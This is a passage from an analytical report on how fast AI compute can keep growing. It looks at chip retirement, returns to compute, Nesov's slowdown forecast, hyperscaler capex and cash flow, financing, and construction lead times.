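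When purchases level off, retirement catches up with them. If owners buy P a year and retire a share δ of the stock, then

*dC/dt = P − δC*

and growth stops at C = P/δ, where every new chip replaces an old one. A stock that tripled yearly while losing chips at a rate of 0.2 a year must have been receiving purchases of 1.10 + 0.20 = 1.30 times its own size. Dividing 1.30 by 0.2 gives the ceiling of 6.5. More generally,

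*ceiling = 1 + L · ln 3*

where L = 1/δ is the average life of a chip in years. The linear path reaches this same level after one average chip lifetime, so a five-year life limits the whole future of the stock to what everlasting chips would provide by year five.

The formula assumes that chips of every age are equally likely to go out of use. If each chip instead worked for exactly five years, the stock would reach 5.5 times its starting level in year five and then stay there.

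How long AI chips last is disputed, partly because people measure different things. In *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last* (2025), the data scientist David Bader estimates that about 9% of AI chips fail each year, compared with 5% of ordinary processors. He expects a chip to be useful for training for 18 to 24 months and for serving users for another five years. The same article cites an estimate that chips might physically last five to ten years but make economic sense for only three to five. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life at one to three years, which would mean that the industry's accounts are too optimistic. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) defends much longer lifespans.

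Companies' accounts are weak evidence of how long servers last, because assuming a longer life raises reported profits. According to the Compute Law Blog, Microsoft reduced a year's depreciation by an estimated $3.7 billion when it extended the assumed life of its servers to six years. Alphabet also assumes six years. Amazon went back to five in January 2025, citing the shorter life of AI equipment.

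| Average life | Basis | Ceiling, as a multiple of year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Middle of Princeton CITP's range | 3.2 |
| 4 years | Middle of the three-to-five-year economic estimate | 5.4 |
| 5 years | Amazon's accounts | 6.5 |
| 6 years | Microsoft's and Alphabet's accounts | 7.6 |
| 11 years | Failures alone, at 9% a year | 13 |

The short lifetimes probably don't apply to the path where everything is flat. Owners scrap working chips early because better ones arrive. Without better chips, they would have reason to keep old ones until they broke, and the ceiling would be closer to 13 than to 5. If chips do keep improving, early scrapping makes sense but no longer imposes a ceiling. With price-performance rising 1.4-fold a year and a fifth of chips retired yearly, the stock ends up about a quarter smaller than it would be without retirement, but still grows 1.4-fold a year.

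Old chips also contribute less to the largest training runs than to the total stock. The median time between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years, according to Epoch AI's guide to chips, but developers keep using such chips for other work long afterwards. If a developer trained its biggest models only on its newest system and paid the same price for each new system, flat price-performance would immediately stop its training runs from growing, even while its total stock kept rising. To benefit from linear growth in the stock, it would have to make old and new chips work together or move other work onto the old ones.

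### Power-law returns and the time horizon

METR's time horizons, which double instead of gaining points, follow different arithmetic. If a time horizon H is a power of compute, H = k·C^γ, then exponential growth in compute gives exponential growth in the horizon. With linear growth in compute,

*H = H₀ · (1 + gt)^γ*

and the horizon grows as a power of time. Starting from year t, the next doubling takes

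*(2^(1/γ) − 1) · (t + 1/g)*

years, which keeps lengthening as t grows. Each doubling takes 2^(1/γ) times as long as the one before.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) provides the figures needed to estimate the exponent, γ. It reports that OpenAI's research and training compute grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon from 2018 to 2025, and estimates that better methods were worth a 3.5-fold increase in compute each year. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, so compute and methods contributed about equally. These figures imply a γ of about 0.5, which means that doubling the horizon with methods fixed takes four times the compute.

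In the researchers' own model, progress in methods depends on the compute available for experiments, so it slows when compute growth slows. The combined exponent is then about 1. The table shows both cases, again with compute tripling every year until year 0.

| Compute and exponent | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripling continues, γ = 0.5 | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
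| Linear, γ = 0.5 | 2.7 years | 10.9 years | 43.7 years |
| Tripling continues, γ = 1 | 0.6 years | 0.6 years | 0.6 years |
| Linear, γ = 1 | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |

With an exponent of 1 and linear compute, a system that starts with a ten-hour horizon gains 11 hours every year and reaches 120 hours after ten years. With an exponent of 0.5, it reaches only 35 hours in the same time. If the exponent were above 1, the horizon would gain more hours each year than the year before, so its plot would still curve upward even though each doubling took longer. An upward curve would therefore be poor evidence that progress was still exponential.

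Slower exponential growth in compute would have a milder effect than linear growth. Whitfill and colleagues derive that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate halves the horizon's. These rates are logarithmic, so half of fivefold growth is 2.2-fold growth. With an exponent of 1, if compute went from tripling each year to growing 1.4-fold a year, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from about eight months to two years and then stay constant.

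To test whether a power law holds when methods don't change, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope fitted across 30 data points explained 91% of the variation that remained after they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% after they corrected for the larger Llama models having been trained on no more text than the smaller ones. But they inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and the curve levelled off somewhat at the top. They don't regard the test as decisive. If the levelling off is real, the exponent shrinks as compute grows, and doubling times on the linear path would lengthen even faster than the table shows.

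### Nesov's calculation

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, applied similar reasoning to the largest training systems. He started from the computers used to train three generations of models.

| Year | Training system | Operations per second | FLOP in one run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips, used for GPT-4 | 7.2×10¹⁸ | 2×10²⁵ | not given |
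| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 1×10²⁰ | 3×10²⁶ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips at Abilene, Texas | 1.1×10²¹ | 4×10²⁷ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | If the trend continues | 1.5×10²² | 5×10²⁸ | $140 billion |

Speed grew about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55 times a year. Between the 2024 and 2026 systems, cost rose 2.35-fold a year and price-performance about 1.4-fold. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the 2028 figure just about plausible, but thought nobody would pay the 2030 figure unless AI had become far more capable by then. Buyers' finances already show strain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that by the third quarter of 2026, five large technology companies would spend more on capital investment than their operations brought in.

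When funding stops growing, the computing power of training systems grows only as fast as price-performance improves. Growth falls from 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold, or from 0.55 orders of magnitude a year to 0.146, so scaling becomes nearly four times slower. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4-fold a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until 2050. If returns to computing power are logarithmic and methods stay fixed, those 22 years would bring no more progress than the previous six.

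Nesov's growth rate has held up reasonably well. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI. His cost estimates for 2030 are more doubtful. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which draws on more than 500 systems, projects that the leading one in 2030 would cost $200 billion. Starting from his $4–5 billion in 2024, that implies costs growing about 1.9 times a year, and spending would reach $140 billion in 2029 instead of 2028. That would delay the slowdown by about a year but not change the pace after it.

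### The supply-side reply

A commenter on the post objected to calculating growth from dollars, because chip prices include profits that could shrink. He instead multiplied chip performance per square millimetre by the area of chips produced and the share of them used in one run. He expected these to grow 1.35-fold, 1.65-fold and 1.5-fold a year over the following three years, for a total of about 3.4-fold a year, close to Nesov's figure. Some of that growth could happen only once, because AI chips used just 5% to 10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them, and were rapidly taking up spare capacity. After that, he guessed, production would grow 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold, for a total of 1.56-fold. Growth would then slow by a factor of 2.8 instead of 3.7.

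Nesov replied that profit margins could account for only part of the difference. They make up at most about 60% of a system's cost, and eliminating them would save 2.8 of the 22 years. If margins fell quickly, the saving would come before 2030, making the later slowdown look even sharper. But he accepted that spending would probably not stay flat for two decades. After inflation, the largest technology companies of 2025 could afford three to four times the yearly capital spending of the biggest projects of the dot-com boom. Assuming a similar rise by 2050, he estimated that a training system would cost $840 billion, six times the 2028 figure. This would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward by five years, to 2045.

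The two estimates then agree on growth of about 1.55 times a year. One multiplies production growth of 1.3 by efficiency gains of 1.2, and the other multiplies spending growth of 1.1 by price-performance growth of 1.4. Scaling would be nearly three times slower than between 2022 and 2028. The agreement offers only limited reassurance, because both men adjusted rough guesses until their estimates matched. Nesov also foresaw bankruptcies in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower base. He said he couldn't rule out the whole scenario, but he didn't present it as the likely one.

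Another participant thought that if growth in compute slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn how to use much larger systems, and research keeps benefiting for a while from the compute already in place.

### Slower progress is not a plateau

Nesov expects AI progress to slow only as much as the growth of compute does, not to stop. If progress became three times slower, improvements that used to take two and a half years would take seven and a half. Users might call that stagnation, particularly if companies released the gains in small steps. Epoch AI also sees no reason to expect a "wall" if growth in frontier compute slows around 2029.

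Nesov thinks the second 2,000-fold increase would be worth less than the first in one respect, because developers would run short of text. Many current models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which saves compute but requires more text. For a design that activates one part in 32, he estimates that a run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023, including poor material. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, but this run would need to repeat 100 trillion tokens 14 times. They might turn to video or reinforcement learning instead, but they could no longer use the scaling curves for fresh text to predict how much they would gain.

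### Linear growth as the limiting case

The yearly growth factor of compute purchases is the growth factor of spending multiplied by that of price-performance. If this factor stays above 1, the stock of compute eventually grows exponentially at the same rate. If it is exactly 1, the stock grows linearly until retirements catch up. If it stays below 1, the stock levels off even if chips last forever. For example, if purchases fell by 20% a year after years of tripling, the stock would level off at only 5.9 times its size when the decline began. Compute would grow linearly for long only if chips were very durable and purchases stayed almost perfectly constant.

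One commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that chip sales pay for chip research, so flat spending might eventually halt improvements in price-performance as well. Nesov answered that semiconductor advances take many years and that the benefits of this decade's spending have yet to appear. Even if the commenter is right, chips would probably keep improving for some time after spending levelled off.

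The first step is therefore likely to be a fall to a lower exponential rate, and a mild version of it may already have begun. Quarterly chip sales have grown more slowly since 2023, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Under logarithmic returns, slowing from 3-fold to 2.6-fold annual growth reduces the yearly progress that comes from compute by 13%. Slowing further to 1.4-fold growth would reduce what remains by about two thirds.

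If spending levelled off but chips kept improving, growth in computing power would be hard to tell apart from linear growth for the first few years. After one year, the stock of computing power would be 2.3 times its starting size, compared with 2.1 times if chips stopped improving. That difference is well within the uncertainty of current estimates of how many chips are running. By year five, the stock would be 15 times its starting size with improving chips and 6.5 times without.

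## How long spending on compute can keep growing

The cost of training frontier models has grown about 3.5-fold a year, much faster than total spending on AI. Much of that total comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Their capital spending grows by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis of who uses the world's AI compute. A few developers can increase their use of compute faster than these companies add capacity only by taking it from other users, and eventually those users will have little left.

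### Lasting and one-off sources of growth

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, an increase of 0.60 orders of magnitude. The table splits that growth into four parts, using Epoch AI's rounded figures.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher capex | 1.7 | 0.23 | When spending reaches its ceiling |
| Better price-performance | 1.3 | 0.11 | When chips stop improving |
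| Unusually fast growth of the world's stock | 1.36 | 0.13 | Within a few years |
| OpenAI's larger share of the stock | 1.33 | 0.13 | When other users have little left |
| Total | 4 | 0.60 | |

The third row needs explaining because capex and price-performance together account for purchases of compute growing 2.2-fold a year, yet the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. Nvidia's AI sales had jumped more than fourfold in 2023, so the existing stock was still small next to each year's purchases. Blackwell chips also improved price-performance by more than the usual 30%. If purchases keep growing 2.2-fold a year, the stock can't keep tripling for long.

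The factors in the last two rows accounted for more than two fifths of OpenAI's compute growth, and neither can last. If capex also levelled off, better chips would be the only remaining source of growth, and compute would take almost nine years, rather than 20 months, to grow tenfold.

Anthropic's deal with xAI shows how one developer can gain a lot of compute without adding to the world's stock of chips. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause.

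### How two developers could absorb the world's compute

OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. The five developers with the most compute, which were these two, xAI, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, probably had less than half. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and AI for images, biology and robotics. Google owned about a quarter of the world's compute, but around half of its machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business.

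Epoch AI illustrates what could happen next with two developers that together hold 20% of the world's compute. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year and reaches roughly 80% within five years. The second row of the table shows the same calculation if the world's stock grows only as fast as capex and price-performance can sustain.

| Growth of the world's stock | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
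|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |
| 2.2-fold a year | 20% | 36% | 66% | over 100% | – | – |

Epoch AI calls its example naïve, and the first row is too generous. For the stock to keep tripling every year while chips improve by 30% a year, buyers would have to multiply capex by about 2.3 every year, reaching 65 times the starting level after five years. If capex keeps growing by 70% a year instead, the two developers would need every AI chip in the world before the end of the third year. Google and Meta are not going to give up the chips that run their advertising, so the two developers would have to slow down well before then.

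Once their share stops rising, they can grow only as fast as the world's stock. A slowdown from fourfold to 2.2-fold annual growth is a drop from 0.60 to 0.34 orders of magnitude a year. Under logarithmic returns, progress from compute would then be 43% slower, even though nobody had cut spending.

OpenAI's plans imply slightly slower growth. It expects its data centres to draw a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, compared with 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, after tripling in both 2024 and 2025. With more efficient chips, its compute might still grow 3.3-fold a year. Money isn't yet the obvious constraint, since OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

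### AI spending as a share of output

Once the leading developers can no longer take capacity from others, their growth depends on how fast total spending grows. Worldwide AI capex in 2026 is nearly $1 trillion, which is almost 1% of gross world product, or 3% of US GDP, according to Epoch AI. Other estimates of the boom's size range from 0.5% to 5% because people count different things.

Two of the main sources use US national statistics. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, counts data centres and the factories that make chips and other computer hardware, and assumes that the equipment in a data centre costs three times as much as the building. Epoch AI leaves out the factories, adds networking equipment, and counts business spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend as AI spending.

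| What is counted | Share | Of what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capex worldwide | almost 1% | gross world product | 2026 |
| AI capex worldwide | 3% | US GDP | 2026 |
| US data-centre build-out, Epoch AI's method | 1.4% | US GDP | early 2026 |
| US data centres and hardware factories | 1% | US GDP | mid-2025 |
| US data centres alone | 0.5% | US GDP | 2025 |
| All US investment in computing, with software | 5% | US GDP | mid-2025 |

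The 3% figure is the easiest to misread because it divides the whole world's spending by one country's output. The share of gross world product is the most consistent measure of how close spending is to a ceiling, but it is also the least precise because it mixes AI chips with ordinary servers wherever companies don't report them separately. Company totals are a poor substitute. Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $78.7 billion, but only $51.1 billion was for its cloud business, and the rest included warehouses and delivery.

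Forecasters have tended to underestimate this spending. Aldasoro and colleagues collected projections in which US data-centre spending rose from 0.5% of GDP to between 0.8% and 1.3% over five years. Within months, Epoch AI's measure stood at 1.4%. The two definitions differ, so part of that gap is not real growth, but spending still came close to the five-year projections within the first year.

### Seventy percent a year

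Suppose AI capex is 0.9% of gross world product in 2026 and the world economy grows by 5% a year, including inflation. If capex grows by 70% a year, its share of gross world product rises by 62% a year. The table projects this growth rate and three slower ones forward as arithmetic, not as a forecast.

| Growth of capex | Share in 2028 | Share in 2030 | First year above 5% | First year above 10% |
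|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% a year | 2.4% | 6.2% | 2030 | 2031 |
| 50% a year | 1.8% | 3.7% | 2031 | 2033 |
| 35% a year | 1.5% | 2.5% | 2033 | 2036 |
| 20% a year | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2039 | 2045 |

The dates in the first row depend little on the starting point. Whether the share in 2026 is 0.8% or 1.0%, it passes 5% in 2030 and 10% in 2031 or 2032. If spending kept growing at that rate, it would exceed total world output by 2036.

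Two developers that kept quadrupling their compute every year would reach the same levels even sooner, even if no one else bought any chips. They account for a fifth of today's spending, or about 0.18% of gross world product. If chips improved by 30% a year, the two developers would have to spend 3.1 times as much each year, and their spending would reach 4.5% of gross world product in 2029 and 13% in 2030. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI made the whole economy grow dramatically faster, which depends on the returns AI brings in.

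No known law sets the ceiling on AI spending at 5% or 10%, but the exact level matters little while growth is fast. If spending grows 70% a year, doubling the ceiling from 5% to 10% delays the slowdown by less than a year and a half.

### Past investment booms

Other booms give some idea of how much private investors have been willing to spend. Aldasoro and colleagues compare how much investment rose, as a share of national GDP, during several booms. The AI boom, at about 1% of US GDP in mid-2025, was still one of the smaller ones.

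| Boom | Years | Rise in investment compared with AI in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US shale oil | 2003–2014 | about the same |
| US computing and telecoms (dot-com) | 1994–2000 | twice as large |
| Australian mining | 2005–2012 | more than five times as large |
| Japanese commercial property | 1984–1991 | more than five times as large |

Older cases reached higher shares of output. British railway building peaked at around 7% of national income in the late 1840s. At the height of the Second World War, the United States devoted roughly two fifths of its output to the war. Spending on railways and Australian mines exceeded 2% or 3% of output, so that level is not an obvious ceiling.

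These booms don't show that AI could take 5% or 7% of world output, however, because they happened in single countries, which could borrow from abroad and buy equipment made elsewhere. Foreign money paid for much of Australia's mining boom. The world as a whole has no outside source of money or equipment. It invests roughly a quarter of its output in everything from housing to power stations, so AI at 5% of gross world product would take a fifth of all investment, and at 10% it would take two fifths. Other investment would have to fall, or people would have to consume less. The war economy managed this through rationing and a government that could order car factories to build bombers, so it is little evidence of what shareholders will do voluntarily.

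The other reason is that high levels did not last. The booms in the table lasted six to eleven years. After such booms, GDP growth slowed by more than a percentage point on average, and the dot-com boom had the worst aftermath although it was small relative to the economy. Counting from 2023, a seven-year AI boom would end in 2030. Half a dozen cases are too few to establish how long a boom normally lasts, but none of them is a precedent for sustaining 70% growth through the 2030s.

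### Cash flow and the cost of old chips

The limit on spending depends on who pays. The hyperscalers have so far paid mostly from operating cash flow, the money their ordinary business brings in after running costs. Free cash flow is what remains after subtracting capital expenditure. When it is negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

In the third quarter of 2026, three of the four largest spenders were in that position. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capex at more than $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier. The table also shows free cash flow, from the *Financial Times* via Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, and share price reactions, from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

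| Company | Capex, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Capex planned for 2026 | Shares after the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion | down about 7% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion | down almost 13% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion | up about 4% at first |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion | fell |

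Meta's free cash flow for the quarter was negative for the first time since the company went public in 2012. In the same quarter a year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow over the twelve months to September fell by 70% to $62 billion.

A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit. Amazon earned $20.7 billion in the quarter, and its operations brought in $168.3 billion over twelve months, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026). Its free cash flow also turned negative in 2022 and later recovered. Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine. These companies can afford a few quarters of negative free cash flow, but if capex kept growing by 70% a year, it would stay negative for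 longer than that.

Alphabet still has large savings. It held $265 billion in cash and securities, and its operations produced $42.3 billion in one quarter, a yearly rate of about $170 billion, as IBTimes UK reports in *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). If capex rose by 70%, from $200 billion to $340 billion, and operating cash flow stayed flat, the gap would be $170 billion and the savings would last about a year and a half. They would last longer if cash flow grew, but it would have to grow by 70% to match capex growth, and Alphabet's revenue grew by only 25%.

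While spending on servers is growing, only part of it shows up in reported profit. Companies deduct the price of a server from profit over its assumed life, which is six years for Alphabet. If spending on servers has grown by 70% a year, the yearly deduction for all the servers in use is only about 39% of current annual spending. If spending then stays flat for six years, the deduction rises to 100% of annual spending. A slowdown would therefore relieve the company's cash flow but put more pressure on its reported profit, because it would still be deducting the price of servers bought during the boom.

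Investors can wait for revenue, but AI services must eventually earn enough to replace worn-out chips, cover running costs and provide a return. If capital spending settled at $1 trillion a year, the industry would need well over $1 trillion in yearly revenue from these services. If it settled at 10% of gross world product, customers would have to spend more than a tenth of the world's income on them.

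### Borrowing and investors' patience

Companies can spend more than their cash flow for a time by borrowing. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), an article in the Italian regional outlet LaC News24. The article also cites a Bank of America estimate that hyperscalers' capital expenditure could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, $163 billion more than their operating cash flow.

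On those numbers, 2027 is manageable because cash flow still covers 86% of the spending. The following year is harder, because if capex grew by another 70% and cash flow by 20%, the gap would widen to almost $800 billion, more than three and a half times the value of the bonds sold in the first nine months of 2026. The asset manager AllianceBernstein, in a commentary on Advisor Perspectives, also thinks the companies' own cash may not be enough beyond 2027. It expects them to turn increasingly to debt and equity markets, and warns that the cycle could end abruptly if investors decide they have lent enough.

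Private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies, has become another source of funding. Aldasoro and colleagues found that these funds had lent over $200 billion to AI-related firms, almost 8% of all their loans, up from less than 1% earlier. They estimate that these loans could reach $300 to $600 billion by 2030. Even the upper figure, accumulated over many years, is less than the world now spends on AI in one year. The funds manage about $2.2 trillion, so private credit can finance only part of the build-out.

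Lenders and shareholders also seem to disagree about AI companies' prospects. The companies pay about the same interest margin on these loans as other borrowers, which suggests that lenders see an average risk, while share prices imply exceptional future profits. Aldasoro and colleagues infer that lenders may be underestimating the risk or shareholders overestimating the profits. In either case, lenders or shareholders will eventually want a higher return or supply less money.

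Some shareholders already worry about this spending. Alphabet lost about $500 billion in market value in a day, although revenue at its cloud business had more than doubled. One investor told CNA, in *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026), that capital spending of $300 billion in 2027 could scare the market now that free cash flow was negative. Microsoft, the only one of the four with positive free cash flow, was also the only one whose shares rose at first. Cash flow may not fully explain the difference, because Alphabet's search advertising also disappointed investors and Microsoft's profits beat expectations. But if a company's shares fall when it spends more, selling shares to fund further spending becomes more expensive.

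Chip suppliers are starting to help their customers fund spending on compute. Meta has announced plans to issue $95 billion of securities with the support of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which all sell it chips, according to Finance.ua. This support can keep orders growing for longer, but it also ties the suppliers' finances to their customers', so a cut in spending would hurt both.

### What companies say about 2027

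The October 2026 earnings reports point to further growth but give few numbers. Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026, and Alphabet expected its capex to increase "significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend a combined $1 trillion. In June, Epoch AI had projected that hyperscalers would spend $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

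Spending of a trillion dollars would be about 37% more than this year's $720 to $740 billion, roughly half the recent growth rate. AllianceBernstein's commentary gives a projection of nearly $1.6 trillion for the five largest spenders in 2030, which works out at 20% a year from 2026. It also mentions a technology executive who thinks spending could reach $4 trillion by then, which would require growth of 41% a year from today's worldwide total of $1 trillion. In none of these forecasts does spending keep growing at 70% a year for the rest of the decade.

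These forecasts could well be too low again. In January 2026 the four companies planned to spend a total of about $640 billion that year, and they have since raised their plans by around 14%. According to AllianceBernstein, AI companies raised their capex plans by 131% between May 2025 and May 2026. New spenders also add to the total. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026. If it does, and the other four reach $1 trillion, the five companies' combined spending will grow by 56% in 2027.

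Nvidia's sales, which reflect spending by all its customers, not only the hyperscalers, showed no slowdown. Its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier, according to Nvidia. Within that total, sales to hyperscalers grew by 71%, almost exactly their long-run rate, while sales to smaller AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses grew by 195%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The fastest growth has moved to customers that mostly lack the hyperscalers' profits and depend more on outside money.

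Existing commitments make a sudden stop in 2027 unlikely. Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, including $203 billion in its next financial year, which begins in late January 2027. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Contracts like these keep spending high for a year or two after investors lose enthusiasm, and would make the eventual cutback more painful. The evidence is consistent with spending growing strongly in 2027, increasingly with borrowed money, and facing its first serious financial test in 2028.

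### Earlier predictions of a ceiling

For years, forecasters have expected spending to reach a limit. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two early forecasts. In one, from 2018, Carey extrapolated the rising cost of the largest training runs and concluded that the trend would end in 3.5 to 10 years, when a run would cost 1% of US GDP, the scale of a national megaproject. The trend continued past the early end of his range, in 2021 or 2022, and the late end is 2028.

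Ajeya Cotra made a similar assumption in her 2020 model of when AI might transform the economy. She looked at the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which she estimated at around 0.5% of US GDP for four years, and supposed that one developer might eventually spend up to 1% of the largest country's GDP, then about $200 billion, on a final training run. The most expensive run in a published paper at that time, for DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaStar, had cost roughly $1 million.

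The industry's total spending is now three times Cotra's percentage, but this doesn't refute her ceiling, which applies to a single training run by a single developer. A run occupies part of one company's chips for a few months and costs a small fraction of the world's yearly capex. The training system that Nesov thought just about plausible for 2028 would cost $140 billion to build, still less than 1% of US GDP. If total spending stopped growing, a developer could keep enlarging its biggest run for a while by concentrating more of the world's chips on it, so Cotra's ceiling would take effect later than a ceiling on total spending.

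The best-known failed forecast of a slowdown came in 2022 from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET wrote that the growth of AI's computing power could not continue for long and that the slowdown "may have already begun", because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused congestion between the many processors working on them. It expected researchers to rely less on compute and more on better algorithms and specialised applications. It recommended that governments invest in talented people rather than simply try to outspend their rivals on computing power.

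CSET pointed out that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times the computing power of a landmark model from 2012, an average growth of 5.3-fold a year. From GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in 2025, training compute grew another 1,600-fold, or about 4.3-fold a year. It would have grown 4,100-fold at the earlier rate. CSET was right that the old rate would not last, but growth slowed so little that planning for an end to scaling would have been a mistake.

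The obstacles CSET described were real, but developers overcame them largely by spending more. They bought more chips, reserved production years ahead and built systems in which 100,000 processors work together. CSET's mistake was to judge the limit by what developers were spending at the time instead of what they could raise if the results were good. Today's estimates of a ceiling around $1 trillion could be wrong for the same reason.

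But the failed warning is weaker evidence about the next four years than it seems. If AI capex grew by 70% a year between 2022 and 2026, it started at about 0.13% of gross world product, so that share could grow sevenfold without anyone giving up much. Another sevenfold rise would take it above 6% by 2030, close to the share of Britain's output that went into railways at the peak of its railway boom, but this time as a share of the whole world's output. In 2022 a developer that wanted ten times the budget had to persuade a few companies with large cash reserves, but the companies with the largest reserves are now already spending more than their operations bring in.

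Spending more also eases CSET's second obstacle, the supply of chips, but only after a long delay, because factories and data centres take years to build. In October, Microsoft lowered its planned capital spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because, it said, other companies were late delivering capacity it had ordered. Its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

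## Power, chips and construction time as limits

Microsoft had the money for that capacity, but its suppliers could not deliver on time. Adding compute requires processors, memory, data center space, transformers and power generation. Each takes months or years to build, and a large enough order requires a new factory, so a company that triples its budget may still wait years before the new chips are running.

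### The lead-time argument

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that such waits would soon slow the growth of compute. Investors don't know what a thousandfold larger stock of chips would earn, so they expand it perhaps tenfold at a time and check the returns before paying for the next expansion. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure all at once in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. The lead time, the period between planning a project and releasing the model it produces, grows with the size of the project, so investors wait longer to see the returns from each larger expansion and start the next one later.

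| What the developer has to arrange | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

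Building a very large data centre costs about a hundred times as much as buying chips, and its lead time is two years longer. Edelman and Ho therefore add a year of lead time for every tenfold increase in investment.

They apply this to OpenAI, which in 2025 had over $15 billion worth of compute, a stock that was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would own a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to around 2035. A trillion is less than two factors of ten away from 15 billion, so a delay of five years looks too long at first, but the delays accumulate because every step waits for the one before. A simple formula gives about the same date. Let x be the orders of magnitude added since 2025, and suppose that a 2.2-fold step, which used to take one year, takes 1 + x years. The time needed to reach x is then

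*t = (x + x²/2) / log₁₀ 2.2*

years. For a trillion dollars x is 1.82, and t comes to ten years. Without the squared term it would be just over five.

Under this formula, successive tenfold increases in compute take 4.4, 7.3 and 10.2 years. Each would take 2.9 years with exponential growth, and ten times as long as the last with linear growth. If capability grows with the logarithm of compute, it would eventually rise with the square root of time, a much gentler slowdown than linear growth in compute would cause.

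Edelman and Ho are unsure about the size of the effect. They mostly use a year for each tenfold increase, but they also give a figure of eight months and call four months plausible. The formula puts the trillion-dollar stock in early 2034 if the figure is eight months, and in mid-2032 if it is four. Their argument applies to a developer's total compute, so its largest training run could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if it took a larger share of the chips.

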